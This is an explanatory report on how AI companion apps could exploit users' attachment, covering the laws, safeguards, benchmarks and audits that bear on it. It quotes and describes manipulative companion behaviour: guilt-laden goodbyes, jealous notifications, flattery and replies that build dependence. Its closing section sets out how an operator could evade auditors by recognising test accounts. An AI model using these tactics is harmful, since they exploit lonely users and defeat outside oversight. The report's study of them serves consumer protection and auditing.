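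Attachment could affect this trade-off in either direction. Daniel would lose more by leaving than someone who can easily switch assistants, so he might put up with a lot of political talk from Ruth. But he also knows how she normally talks, so he might notice if she changed. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) describes a woman who wrote love letters to her companion almost every day and had married it in a virtual wedding. When it made discriminatory remarks, she was deeply hurt and suspected, without proof, that someone might be secretly controlling it. Devoted users like her may be among the first to notice a change in a character.

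### Four possible aims

The premises are easier to satisfy for some aims than for others.

| Aim | When the occasion arises | An effect that researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the user in the app | Whenever the user tries to leave | About 80 more seconds after a hint of "one more thing" |
| Sell something | Whenever the user wants advice or visits the shop | Sponsored choices up from 27% to 61% |
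| Change political views | Rarely, unless the character forces the subject | 0.034 SD after eight weeks of stealth |
| Change attitudes to AI | In every conversation | Belief in AI consciousness 5 points higher after a month with a warm model |

These effects can't be ranked because they are measured in different units and come from people who had no long history with the AI. The number of opportunities to persuade can be compared more directly. Users' goodbyes alone give an operator several times as many opportunities as basic income got, not counting notifications or daily rewards.

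Retention also doesn't require changing anyone's opinion. Daniel already wants to talk to Ruth, so she only has to make leaving a little harder. Attachment and motive work together here, though De Freitas and colleagues showed that clumsy pressure makes people want to quit.

The next area of influence is purchases. The operator profits from them directly, a profile can reveal what someone needs, and many of the choices are too minor for the user to resist. Barnes mentions a claim that the Japanese version of Xiaoice turned far more people into customers than coupons or advertising campaigns did. Anyone selling the service would want to make this claim, so it deserves caution, but it is what we would expect if people took a character's recommendation as a friend's.

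The argument is least convincing for political views. Chances to bring up politics are rare, short mentions have little effect, and a scandal could hurt a company far more than the influence helped it. But a small effect can matter in a close vote. A one-point change, if real, would move 10,000 votes for every million users who voted. Without trying to change opinions, an operator could also ask people who already agree with a cause to sign or donate, which worked well in the petition experiments.

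Attitudes to AI deserve more attention than they usually get in this debate. Ruth can influence them without raising the subject, because every conversation with her gives the user evidence about what AI is like. Her operator has an obvious interest in how the public feels about regulating companions. Barnes imagined companies using their companions to make people sympathise with a character who "is afraid of getting modified or shut down" by a new law. The character might not need to mention the law, because a user who believes that Ruth can suffer already has a reason to oppose switching her off. The reaction of Replika's users in 2023 shows how strongly people can object when a company changes their companions. There is no evidence that any company has organised such a campaign.

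### Who might use the influence

The current operator is in the best position to influence users at scale. In the basic-income experiment, the intervention was only one extra paragraph in the assistant's instructions, and Luka's removal of erotic role-play shows that a company can change every character at once. But the operator also has the most to lose if users find out, especially if they are monthly subscribers who could cancel.

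A new owner would inherit the characters and, as the Character.AI sale shows, possibly the conversations too. It might care less about a reputation it didn't build, particularly if it needed to recover the purchase price quickly. But a buyer that plans to run the app for years has the same reasons for restraint as the old owner, and users who know about a sale may watch for changes.

A state could put pressure on a company instead of building an app itself. Barnes notes that two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, went offline in 2017 to be changed so that they would stop criticising the Communist Party. This censorship was easier than persuasion because a company only has to block certain answers. In Barnes's middle scenario, authoritarian states keep chatbots away from controversial subjects and have them gently push opinions on less important ones. Barnes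 also expected that China might restrict romantic chatbots and that heavy-handed propaganda from an AI celebrity could invite ridicule.

If a company trains its model on engagement, the influence could also arise without anyone planning it. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, enough to teach a model a great deal about persuasion. A companion app with 12 million monthly users would collect 36 million conversations in a month if each user had three, and the users might even be paying to use the app.

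What the model learned would depend on what the app could measure. The app immediately records whether Daniel kept using it or bought something. It has no comparable record of whether he changed his mind about taxes, and he may tell Ruth things he doesn't believe. Training on data from ordinary use would therefore improve retention and sales long before it improved political persuasion.

It could still affect his politics indirectly. Barnes warned that models trained on simple customer feedback would tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs. If Daniel is annoyed with the family courts, a model that has learned to keep him talking may agree with him every night until his annoyance becomes a firm belief. Another user with the opposite complaint would get the same treatment, so their views might move further apart without changing the average opinion. An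 experiment that measures movement towards one chosen side would miss this, and anyone searching the model's instructions would find no political agenda.

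## What the law requires of companion apps and games

Very few laws directly address how AI companions influence their users. Most regulate related matters, such as the data a company holds, the tricks that keep people talking, or whether users know they are talking to a machine. In the United States, the states have written most of the new rules. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Some of the strictest rules have yet to take effect.

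| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | In force since 2018 | Everyone |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | All consumers |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Everyone |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | In force since August 2026 | Everyone |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | All consumers, with extra rules for minors |
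| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | All users |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Children |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Signed; companion rules start on 1 January 2027 | All users, with many extra rules for minors |

### Data

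Adults have the broadest protection in the EU. Under the GDPR, a company generally needs Daniel's explicit consent to use information about his health, which probably includes his drinking. He can also object to a company using his data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Italy's regulator has enforced the GDPR against Replika's owner. Consent is the weak point, because a lonely person who wants to start talking will probably agree.

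California's Adam's Law gives children more specific protection. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator may not sell personal information it gathers from a child through a companion chatbot, or use what the child says in a chat to target advertising. If a 15-year-old tells her companion that she needs running shoes and that nobody at school talks to her, the app may show her a shoe advertisement during that session, because the law allows advertising based on an interest in goods she has just expressed. It may not choose the advertisement based on her loneliness, or use her interest in shoes to build a profile of her.

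The law does not define "sell", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a bankruptcy sale like Character.AI's. The ban takes effect too late to apply to that sale.

Adults can benefit from these rules only indirectly. An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child, which means switching off the companion's long-term memory and push notifications by default, and limiting use to an hour per session and two hours a day. Few companies would want to restrict paying adults this way, so most will presumably check ages, and adults will then lose the protection for their data. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator that bars all children only has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so.

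Connecticut's companion rules do not restrict what an operator may do with an adult's conversations. A separate privacy law, SB 4, sets up a register of data brokers, gives people a way to have their data deleted, and regulates prices based on personal data, according to *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

### Tactics that keep people talking or paying

Connecticut has one of the most detailed lists of forbidden tactics. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system that people address in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses and that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it could cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must take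 measures to stop the companion from using eight tactics to prolong their conversations.

| Technique | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Prompting the user to come for emotional support or company | "Bad day? Come and tell me about it." |
| Praising the user excessively | "You're the cleverest person I've ever met." |
| Imitating a romance | "I only ever think about you." |
| Simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave | "Don't go. I'll be all alone." |
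| Isolating the user or encouraging emotional dependence | "Your friends will never understand you as I do." |
| Encouraging secrets from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mum." |
| Discouraging breaks or urging frequent visits | "You don't need a rest yet." |
| Presenting a purchase as necessary to the relationship | "We can only stay friends if you upgrade." |

The list covers much of what researchers have found in real apps, but it is least clear about the tactic that worked best in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which was hinting that the companion had "one more thing" to say. The hint involves no guilt, praise or romance, so a regulator might call it a statement designed to discourage a break while the company says its character was just making conversation. A companion that acts delighted with a $5 hat would probably also be allowed, because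 it has not said that the friendship depends on the hat.

The techniques must also be "intended to extend interaction". Intent is easy to show if a company told its model to beg users to stay, but much harder if the model learned to beg during training or copied it from fiction. Another clause may help, because it covers optimising engagement in any way that disregards the rules for minors. FPF notes that this could cover more than the listed replies.

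The operator's measures must "meet or exceed industry standards", but Irvin and colleagues point out that the act doesn't define this term. Five of the six companion apps in the farewell study used manipulative goodbyes, so current industry standards may not be very demanding. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules.

None of the eight limits protects adults, so this part of the act would not stop Ruth's operator from letting her tell Daniel every night that she will be lonely without him.

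Adam's Law has a similar list for children, but its rules apply whatever the company intended. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively or claiming a special understanding of them. The companion also may not claim to be conscious or capable of emotion. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model made adults slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, so this rule addresses a real effect, but it protects only children. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so a single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

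California may have left a six-month gap in its companion chatbot rules for minors. When operators know a user is a minor, SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires them to tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Adam's Law deletes these duties, apparently from 1 January 2027, but its own rules for conversations with children don't start until 1 July 2027. General consumer and child-protection law would still apply during the gap.

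The main American precedents for games come from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices whatever the customer's age. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle allegations that Fortnite's confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident and that children could spend money without their parents' consent. It also agreed to a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. In January 2025 Cognosphere, the publisher of Genshin Impact, agreed to pay $20 million. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about the cost and odds of winning prizes from loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents, and had unlawfully collected children's data. The settlement barred the company from selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

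Those cases were largely about buttons, prices and odds, which investigators can document with screenshots. A case about a companion's conversation would be harder to prove, because the character says something different to each user. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that in September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into several AI companies about the risks chatbots pose to children. The FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and what they do with users' conversations. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC also has no duty to act on complaints from outside groups, such as the one against Replika.

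The EU may soon have much more specific rules. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban loot boxes for minors and give users an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would also ban dark patterns, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, and require clearer prices for purchases with in-app currencies (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). The currency rule would affect all five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited.

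The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. Daniel, for example, would have to use the off switch himself to disable the features that keep him talking to Ruth, and he is most likely to think about them when he wants to talk to her. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also credits the proposal with significant advances but questions whether it can protect consumers effectively. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so none of the new obligations binds companies yet.

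### Disclosure

Lawmakers agree most on requiring companies to tell people that they are talking to AI. SB 243 requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the companion for a human. Connecticut uses the same test. The operator can either keep a written label on the screen throughout or notify the user at the start of the first conversation in any 24 hours and then every three hours (every hour for a minor). New York requires a reminder every three hours. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

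These notices could help on an app like Linky, where Rauh and colleagues found AI characters alongside many apparent humans who messaged the user. They do little to reduce the AI's influence, because people can know that an adviser is a machine and still follow its advice. A notice about who is paying would tell them more, but in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, such a notice left most of the persuasive effect in place.

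Another part of Connecticut's act, in force since 1 October 2026, requires anyone who sells AI by subscription to tell customers in writing, before they pay, whether the seller can limit or remove features. A new subscriber in Connecticut would therefore know that a change like Replika's in 2023 could happen, but the company could still make it.

### Influencing adults with their own confidences

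Suppose Ruth's operator has worked out that Daniel is at his lowest on Sunday evenings, and has her recommend a €60 sleep aid then. The Connecticut and California companion laws don't clearly forbid this, provided that in California the operator has checked his age. The FTC could call the practice unfair, but it would have to show that it caused substantial harm, that Daniel could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

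The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the case better. Under it, knowingly exploiting a customer's misfortune to influence a purchase counts against a trader if the misfortune is grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. A recent divorce could qualify. The Commission's guidance treats a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision too, so the rule might also apply when Ruth persuades Daniel to stay. A regulator would still have to prove that the operator knew about his situation and used it. The operator's stored notes about him could be good evidence that it knew, but they might not prove that it used the information.

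The AI Act's ban on manipulation may have limited relevance to companion apps and games. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Selling Daniel an unnecessary sleep aid would probably not cause significant harm, while persuading him to spend his savings might. The act separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm. Loneliness after a divorce does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

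If Ruth recommended a candidate instead, the EU's regulation on political advertising might apply. It requires separate, explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertising online, and bans profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions. But it might not cover a companion that expressed political opinions without a sponsor or any connection to a campaign.

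Several European rules therefore limit how companies can use what an adult confides to influence them, though none was written for relationships with an AI. The rules protect Daniel least against changes in his beliefs about AI itself. If a year with Ruth convinces him that AI companions can suffer and that nobody should regulate them, he may not have bought anything or been harmed in a way that a court would recognise.

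China has come closer to regulating the relationship between users and companions. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not design services to make users dependent or replace human contact, or use emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. They would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and get separate consent before training models on their conversations. These protections cover adults as well as children. The draft also bans content that the state considers a threat to national security, so the same regulator would limit what companions could say about the government. The binding rules may differ in detail.

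### When a game character counts as a companion

Most of the American duties depend on whether a character counts as a companion. Connecticut excludes a game's chatbot if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a feature of a video game or gaming system.
2. Its replies are limited to the game or gaming system.
3. It cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other subjects unrelated to the game.

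SB 243 has almost the same exclusion, and Adam's Law keeps it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 243 lost some support after its sponsors exempted video games and smart speakers and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media and another child-safety group withdrew their backing over "industry-friendly exemptions".

Suppose Maya stops at a tavern in a role-playing game. The tavern keeper, Hild, runs on a language model and remembers her from earlier visits. Maya tells Hild that she and her father used to play this game together, and that he died in March.

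Hild probably fits Connecticut's basic definition of a companion, because she responds like a person and can sustain a relationship over many visits. If she forgot Maya after every session, the studio could argue that she doesn't fit the definition.

She is also plainly a feature of the game. Irvin and colleagues worry that a regulator might not treat her as one if another company supplied the language model, as Google did for Fortnite's Darth Vader. That seems unlikely, since games routinely use other companies' software, and no one doubts that the result is part of the game.

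Her reply is harder to classify. "I'm sorry. Your drink is on the house tonight" stays within the fiction. If Hild asks what Maya's father was like, she is talking about a real person, although he did play the game. A regulator could easily decide that grief is a topic "related to mental health", even though it is not an illness. One kind sentence may not amount to a dialogue, but the exclusion depends on what the chatbot *cannot* do. On a strict reading, Hild lost the exclusion as soon as the studio released her, because she was capable of this conversation even if no player ever had it. On a looser reading, good filters would be enough. Irvin and colleagues think that the wording calls for technical barriers and not just a written policy. The players who made Darth Vader swear showed how easily such barriers can fail.

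To stay safely within the exclusion, a studio could have Hild answer, "I know nothing of that, traveller. Will you have some stew?" This would be a cold reply to a grieving player, and a dangerous one if Maya had said that she wanted to die. Operators of companions must detect signs of suicide risk and refer people to help, but a studio whose character qualifies for the exclusion has no such duty under these rules. A sensible studio could still interrupt the fiction to show a crisis line number.

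Without the exclusion, Hild could still talk to an adult about grief, but the studio would need a public protocol for handling signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. It would also have to stop Hild from claiming to be human, which would be awkward because she is a human character in a world that also has elves and dwarves. It would have to give players a notice only if a reasonable person might think a real person was speaking, which is more likely in an online tavern full of other players than in a game Maya plays alone. The rules for minors would restrict the studio more because they would rule out a romance with Hild.

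New York and Nebraska have no exclusion for chatbots tied to a game, according to Irvin and colleagues, though not every game character counts as a companion there. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that New York's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start unprompted exchanges. A tavern keeper who remembers Maya's loss and asks a week later how she is sleeping would fit that definition much better than one who only answers questions about rooms. Nebraska's law covers a "conversational artificial intelligence service", which seems broader than Connecticut's definition of a companion, but it has other exclusions. A studio that sells one game across the country has to follow the strictest state's law or change the character from state to state.

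### Artistic freedom and small studios

Irvin and colleagues are lawyers at Reed Smith, and one of them co-chairs the firm's video games group. They argue that narrow exclusions could discourage games about serious subjects. Their examples include *That Dragon, Cancer*, which retells a four-year-old's illness, and *Pentiment*, which uses violence in Reformation Bavaria to explore faith and justice. A studio that added AI characters to such a game would have to restrict what the characters could talk about or comply with the full companion law. They expect independent studios, which make many of the most inventive games, to suffer most because these studios cannot afford large legal and engineering teams.

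The objection about artistic freedom is weaker than these examples suggest. Writers can put grief, suicide and romance into scripted dialogue without creating an AI companion. An AI character can also discuss these subjects with adults if the studio follows the rules for AI companions.

JCOTS argues in its report that the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features, such as flattery and prolonging conversations, whatever a company calls its product. A game's tavern keeper who remembers a player's secrets and pleads with her not to log off could therefore do the same harm as a companion app. The commission admits that there is still little evidence that particular features cause harm across the population, but it considers the observed cases serious enough to justify legislation.

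The same report also supports the studios in part, by recommending that laws target design features rather than content. Connecticut's exclusion depends largely on what a character talks about. It might exempt a character that begs players to stay but talks only about the game, and not one that comforts a grieving player and then ends the conversation. A better test would be whether the character remembers personal confidences, contacts players uninvited, or presses them to stay or pay.

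The objection about small studios is stronger. Connecticut's companion rules apply to operators of any size but exclude suppliers of AI models who do not "solely determine" how others use them. The duties would therefore probably fall on a three-person studio and not on the large company whose model it uses, though the large company would usually be better able to test the model. Adam's Law exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032, but they still have to follow the rest of the law.

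Connecticut also plans a pilot programme in which approved outside organisations check AI systems. A studio whose system passed could use the result as evidence if an injured player sued, but not if the attorney general brought the case.

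## Safeguards in design, measurement and auditing

Outside organisations that check companion apps, as Connecticut plans to let some do, have to decide what to look for. An operator can influence many users only if several things go right, so a safeguard can work by preventing just one of them.

| Safeguard | Link it would break | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier between conversations and advertising or sales | Choosing whom to approach, when and with what | The operator, with a regulator checking |
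| Deletion or fresh consent when a company changes hands | A new owner's access to old confidences | The seller, the buyer or a bankruptcy court |
| A plain goodbye | Turning attachment into more time in the app | The operator or the supplier of its AI model |
| No purchases framed as care for the character | Turning attachment into spending | The operator or an app store |
| Limits on unprompted messages | The character's chances to raise a subject | The operator, a phone maker or the user |
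| Training judged over weeks | Rewarding a model for a strong first impression | Whoever trains the model |

Knox and colleagues, who propose several similar measures, call their recommendations preliminary. The evidence for the others is mostly indirect too.

### Keeping confidences out of the shop

Suppose the operator of Daniel's app keeps his conversations in one database and runs its shop from another. The software that writes Ruth's replies can look up his divorce and his drinking, while the software that chooses offers can access only his purchase history. The operator can still sell him a sleep aid, but it can't use his conversations to time the offer for Sunday evening, when he feels worst.

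A barrier would probably protect Daniel's money better than his political opinions, because a profile seems more useful for choosing whom to approach and when than for strengthening an argument.

Ruth herself is the weak point because she needs Daniel's confidences to be good company. If her instructions also tell her to recommend products, she can use those confidences to sell to him without any data crossing the barrier. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep sales targets out of her instructions and purchases out of her training. Scores based on Daniel's conversations can also leak what he confided. An engineer might pass a "likely to buy tonight" score to the shop without realizing that it is private, because it contains none of Daniel's words.

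None of this is visible on the screen, but an outside auditor could test for it with pairs of accounts. The auditor would buy the same things on both accounts, confide being lonely on only one, and compare the offers each receives. The same method would work in Maya's football game, using two accounts with the same spending but different numbers of lost matches.

### When the company changes hands

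Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how a consent rule can fail. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer of users' data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one. The court later ordered one, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy but cannot block the sale.

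Fresh consent would mean asking every user again once they can know who the buyer is and what it plans to do. Many of Character.AI's accounts probably belong to people who no longer use it. If the company deleted the chats of everyone who didn't reply, inactive users would lose little, and the buyer could not search what they had confided.

Consent is a weaker safeguard for someone like Daniel, who will accept the new owner, whatever he thinks of it, if the alternative is losing Ruth. It would be fairer for the company to let Ruth and a few notes about him move across, and to ask him separately about the old transcripts and about any use of his data beyond running the service.

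Jones points out that Character.AI offered its models and training datasets for sale or licence along with users' conversations. If those datasets include the conversations, deleting the transcripts would still leave another copy, as well as any model trained on them. Knox and colleagues want companies to publish a plan at launch for what happens if the service closes, possibly backed by insurance. Insurance would help because a bankrupt company has little money left to carry out such a plan.

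### Goodbyes, gifts and messages

A plain goodbye is the best supported of the six safeguards. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left sooner after a neutral reply than after a manipulative one, and Flourish shows that a real app can do without such replies. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions also accept the end of a relationship gracefully. One woman they interviewed had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the character told her it had missed her.

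If an operator bans a companion from urging users to stay when they say goodbye, the companion may do more of it earlier in the conversation. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that always had another question, which gives the user no natural moment to leave. General-purpose models often do this too. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that in emotional conversations, ten models avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of tests. The tests deliberately put models under pressure, and a strict judge might fail a reply for saying "tell me more", as good listeners do. But if almost every model fails, a rule that covers only goodbyes will leave most of the pressure on users to keep talking.

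The rule also needs an exception. If Daniel's goodbye suggests that he means to kill himself, "Sleep well!" would be a terrible answer.

A simple rule for purchases would be that the character never asks for one, hints at one or becomes warmer after one, and that shop messages are written in the company's name. An auditor could then check whether a character's thank-you broke the rule without having to judge whether it was manipulative. The rule would not catch the BIMOBIMO boyfriend whose quarrels used up a woman's free messages, because he never mentioned money. An operator could prevent this by letting users finish a quarrel for free.

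Limits on unprompted messages would make a companion wait for users to raise a suitable topic, as the assistant in the basic-income experiment did. Some unprompted messages also pressure users directly. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with him, and adding, "I could be better." Another participant suspected that the platform sent such messages partly to get her to chat, but she still felt that her companion might be the one who needed company.

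Limiting the number of messages a companion app sends would not stop it from acting jealous to bring users back. An operator allowed one message a day would probably test several and keep whichever drew the most people back, which might be a jealous one. The operator would also have to restrict what the messages say, or send only those the user has asked for, such as a greeting at eight.

### Judging training over weeks

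A company that trains its model on ratings of short chats will tend to make it too warm, since the appeal of warmth faded over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The company could instead randomly assign users to different versions and ask them a month later whether they are glad of the time they spent and how often they have seen friends.

Comparing versions needs many people because the effects are small. A company would need roughly 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about the size of the change in loneliness when Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks. Replika could easily run a test that large, but a three-person studio could not.

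Which outcome a company measures matters more than how long it waits to measure it. Measuring who is still subscribed after a month may reward dependence even more reliably than measuring first impressions. Surveys are also flawed, because people who quit in distress may never answer them and a model might learn to make users report that they are happy. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking signs of harm such as social withdrawal, but an operator would then have to analyse private conversations more closely, which creates more of the sensitive data that a barrier is supposed to contain.

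### What three benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare models. Three benchmarks cover much of the behaviour that worries people about companion apps. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots' replies for dark patterns. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond when users treat them as companions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who grow more attached as a conversation goes on. Lower scores are better on all three.

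| | DarkBench | INTIMA | CoMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 660 single prompts | 368 single prompts | 800 conversations of up to 12 turns |
| Models | 14 | 6 on the public leaderboard | 8 |
| Score | Share of replies with a dark pattern | Share of replies that reinforce companionship | Average from 0 (keeps boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces attachment) |
| Lowest and highest | 30% and 61% | 59.5% and 95.2% | 0.14 and 0.99 |

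DarkBench tests chatbots for six dark patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. The most relevant to companion apps is "user retention", which appeared in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The name is misleading, because Kran and colleagues counted attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially ones that misrepresent what a chatbot is, and did not measure whether anyone kept using the chatbot. They wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so 77% is not the rate in everyday use, and all 14 models tested are now old.

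To build the INTIMA benchmark, Kaffee and colleagues selected 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI, identified the behaviours they described, and used language models to write prompts for 31 of those behaviours. In one prompt, the user says the AI is the only one who truly understands them. Gemma-3's reply included the words "really brightens my day", while Phi-4's mentioned professional counsellors. The researchers then used another model, Qwen-3, to assess how far each reply reinforced companionship or set boundaries, and a single reply could do both.

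Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable, but scores on the *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* support this for only some models. Claude Sonnet reinforced companionship in 91.7% of replies to users who disclosed a struggle, compared with 72% when users talked about intimacy. Phi-4 did so in 35.7% of replies to vulnerable users, compared with 74.2% for intimacy, and o3-mini also did best with vulnerable users. Developers can therefore avoid the worrying drop in boundaries for vulnerable users.

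*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) notes that the original INTIMA scores came from one judge and one reply per prompt. The paper used three AI judges instead, and all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. This suggests the scoring is consistent, though AI judges can share the same mistakes.

CoMPASS more closely simulates how attachment develops. A language model plays one of four people, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widower who starts with small talk. Depending on the conversation, he increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, expresses growing affection, lets it make his decisions, does all three, or does none. The researchers score each of the chatbot's replies on seven signals. One Grok model, told that the user relied on it, answered, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

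The highest average, 0.99, is still roughly "neutral" on the CoMPASS scale, partly because the averages include conversations in which the user did not become attached. By the twelfth turn of conversations with users who escalated in all three ways, both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5, while the two Claude models stayed below 0.5. Models from the same company behaved alike whatever their size, which suggests that training choices matter and that companies could change the behaviour.

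The ranking of the eight models is more trustworthy than their scores. Claude did best, and the same Claude model played the users and acted as the main judge, which could have favored Claude. However, the second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order. The two judges' scores differed much more in the size of the gaps between models. The worst model scored seven times as high as the best with Claude as the judge, and 2.4 times as high with GPT-5.2. In 7 of 24 comparisons, the judges' scores also differed on whether pressure from the user had made a model's replies better or worse.

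### What the text leaves out

All three benchmarks test models rather than products like the one Daniel uses. Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies add to their models, and they note that nagging might appear in apps that send push notifications. CoMPASS covers only how a model responds to a user's advances, so it would miss a companion that starts an argument unprompted.

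Suppose Ruth answers Daniel's goodbye with "Good night, sleep well." She would presumably score well on any of these benchmarks. But on the screen, her animated face falls, a bar shows that their relationship is 20 points short of the next level, and an offer for a half-price hat appears with a tiny "X" in the corner. To catch this, an auditor would need a screen recording, as in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, and would have to return over several weeks to see the app's notifications and how it uses its memory of the user.

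Public prompts also become less useful as tests once companies train on them. Kran and colleagues suggest using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. That could improve the models, but the company would then need different prompts to check whether the dark patterns had also become less common outside the benchmark.

### Detecting stealth persuasion from outside

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could look for it. An auditor would write a fixed set of prompts, send each one many times, store the replies and repeat this every month. If an assistant went from mentioning basic income in 10% of its replies about job losses to mentioning it in 50%, the auditor would see that its behavior had changed.

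The number of conversations an auditor needs depends on how often the message appears. If a share *p* of conversations carry it, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* independent conversations is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the stealth experiment, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need 87 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one mention, assuming that these conversations resemble those of ordinary users and that the detector catches every mention. If the detector caught only half of them, the auditor would need 175 conversations.

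Auditors need far fewer prompts if they ask about the right subject, because those prompts trigger the persuasion. The 50% in the table is invented, and the abortion example assumes that the operator pushes its view every time the subject comes up. Only 0.04% of conversations in the experiment were about abortion.

| What the auditor talks about | Share carrying the message | Conversations for a 95% chance |
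|---|---|---|
| Anything, when the operator is pushing a view on abortion | 0.04% | about 7,500 |
| Anything, when the operator is pushing a view on basic income | 3.4% | 87 |
| Job losses, when the operator is pushing a view on basic income | 50% | 5 |

However, the auditor has to guess the subject, and one mention of it proves little. An honest assistant will sometimes bring up basic income when someone asks about losing their job, so the auditor has to check whether it does so more often than before. A rise from 10% to 50% of replies would be obvious from 50 replies in each period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, the auditor would need nearly 700 from each.

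Counting mentions would not show which side the assistant's replies favor, and that side may vary between users, as it did in the experiment. An auditor could miss this variation by using a single account or averaging the replies to many, so the audit needs accounts that express different views. As Velez and colleagues note, a company that pushed a general left- or right-wing line would be easier to catch, because the slant would affect replies on many subjects.

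A change may also have an innocent cause, such as a new version of the model. When the underlying model is publicly available, the auditor can send it the same prompts directly. If the slant appears only in the app, it more likely comes from the operator's instructions or the operator's own training of the model.

### How an operator could fool an auditor

An auditor's account is easy to recognise because it is new, asks the same questions every month and never buys in-game items. An operator could also avoid detection without identifying the account. If it told its characters to avoid politics with anyone who joined in the past three months, every new test account would get replies without political content. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

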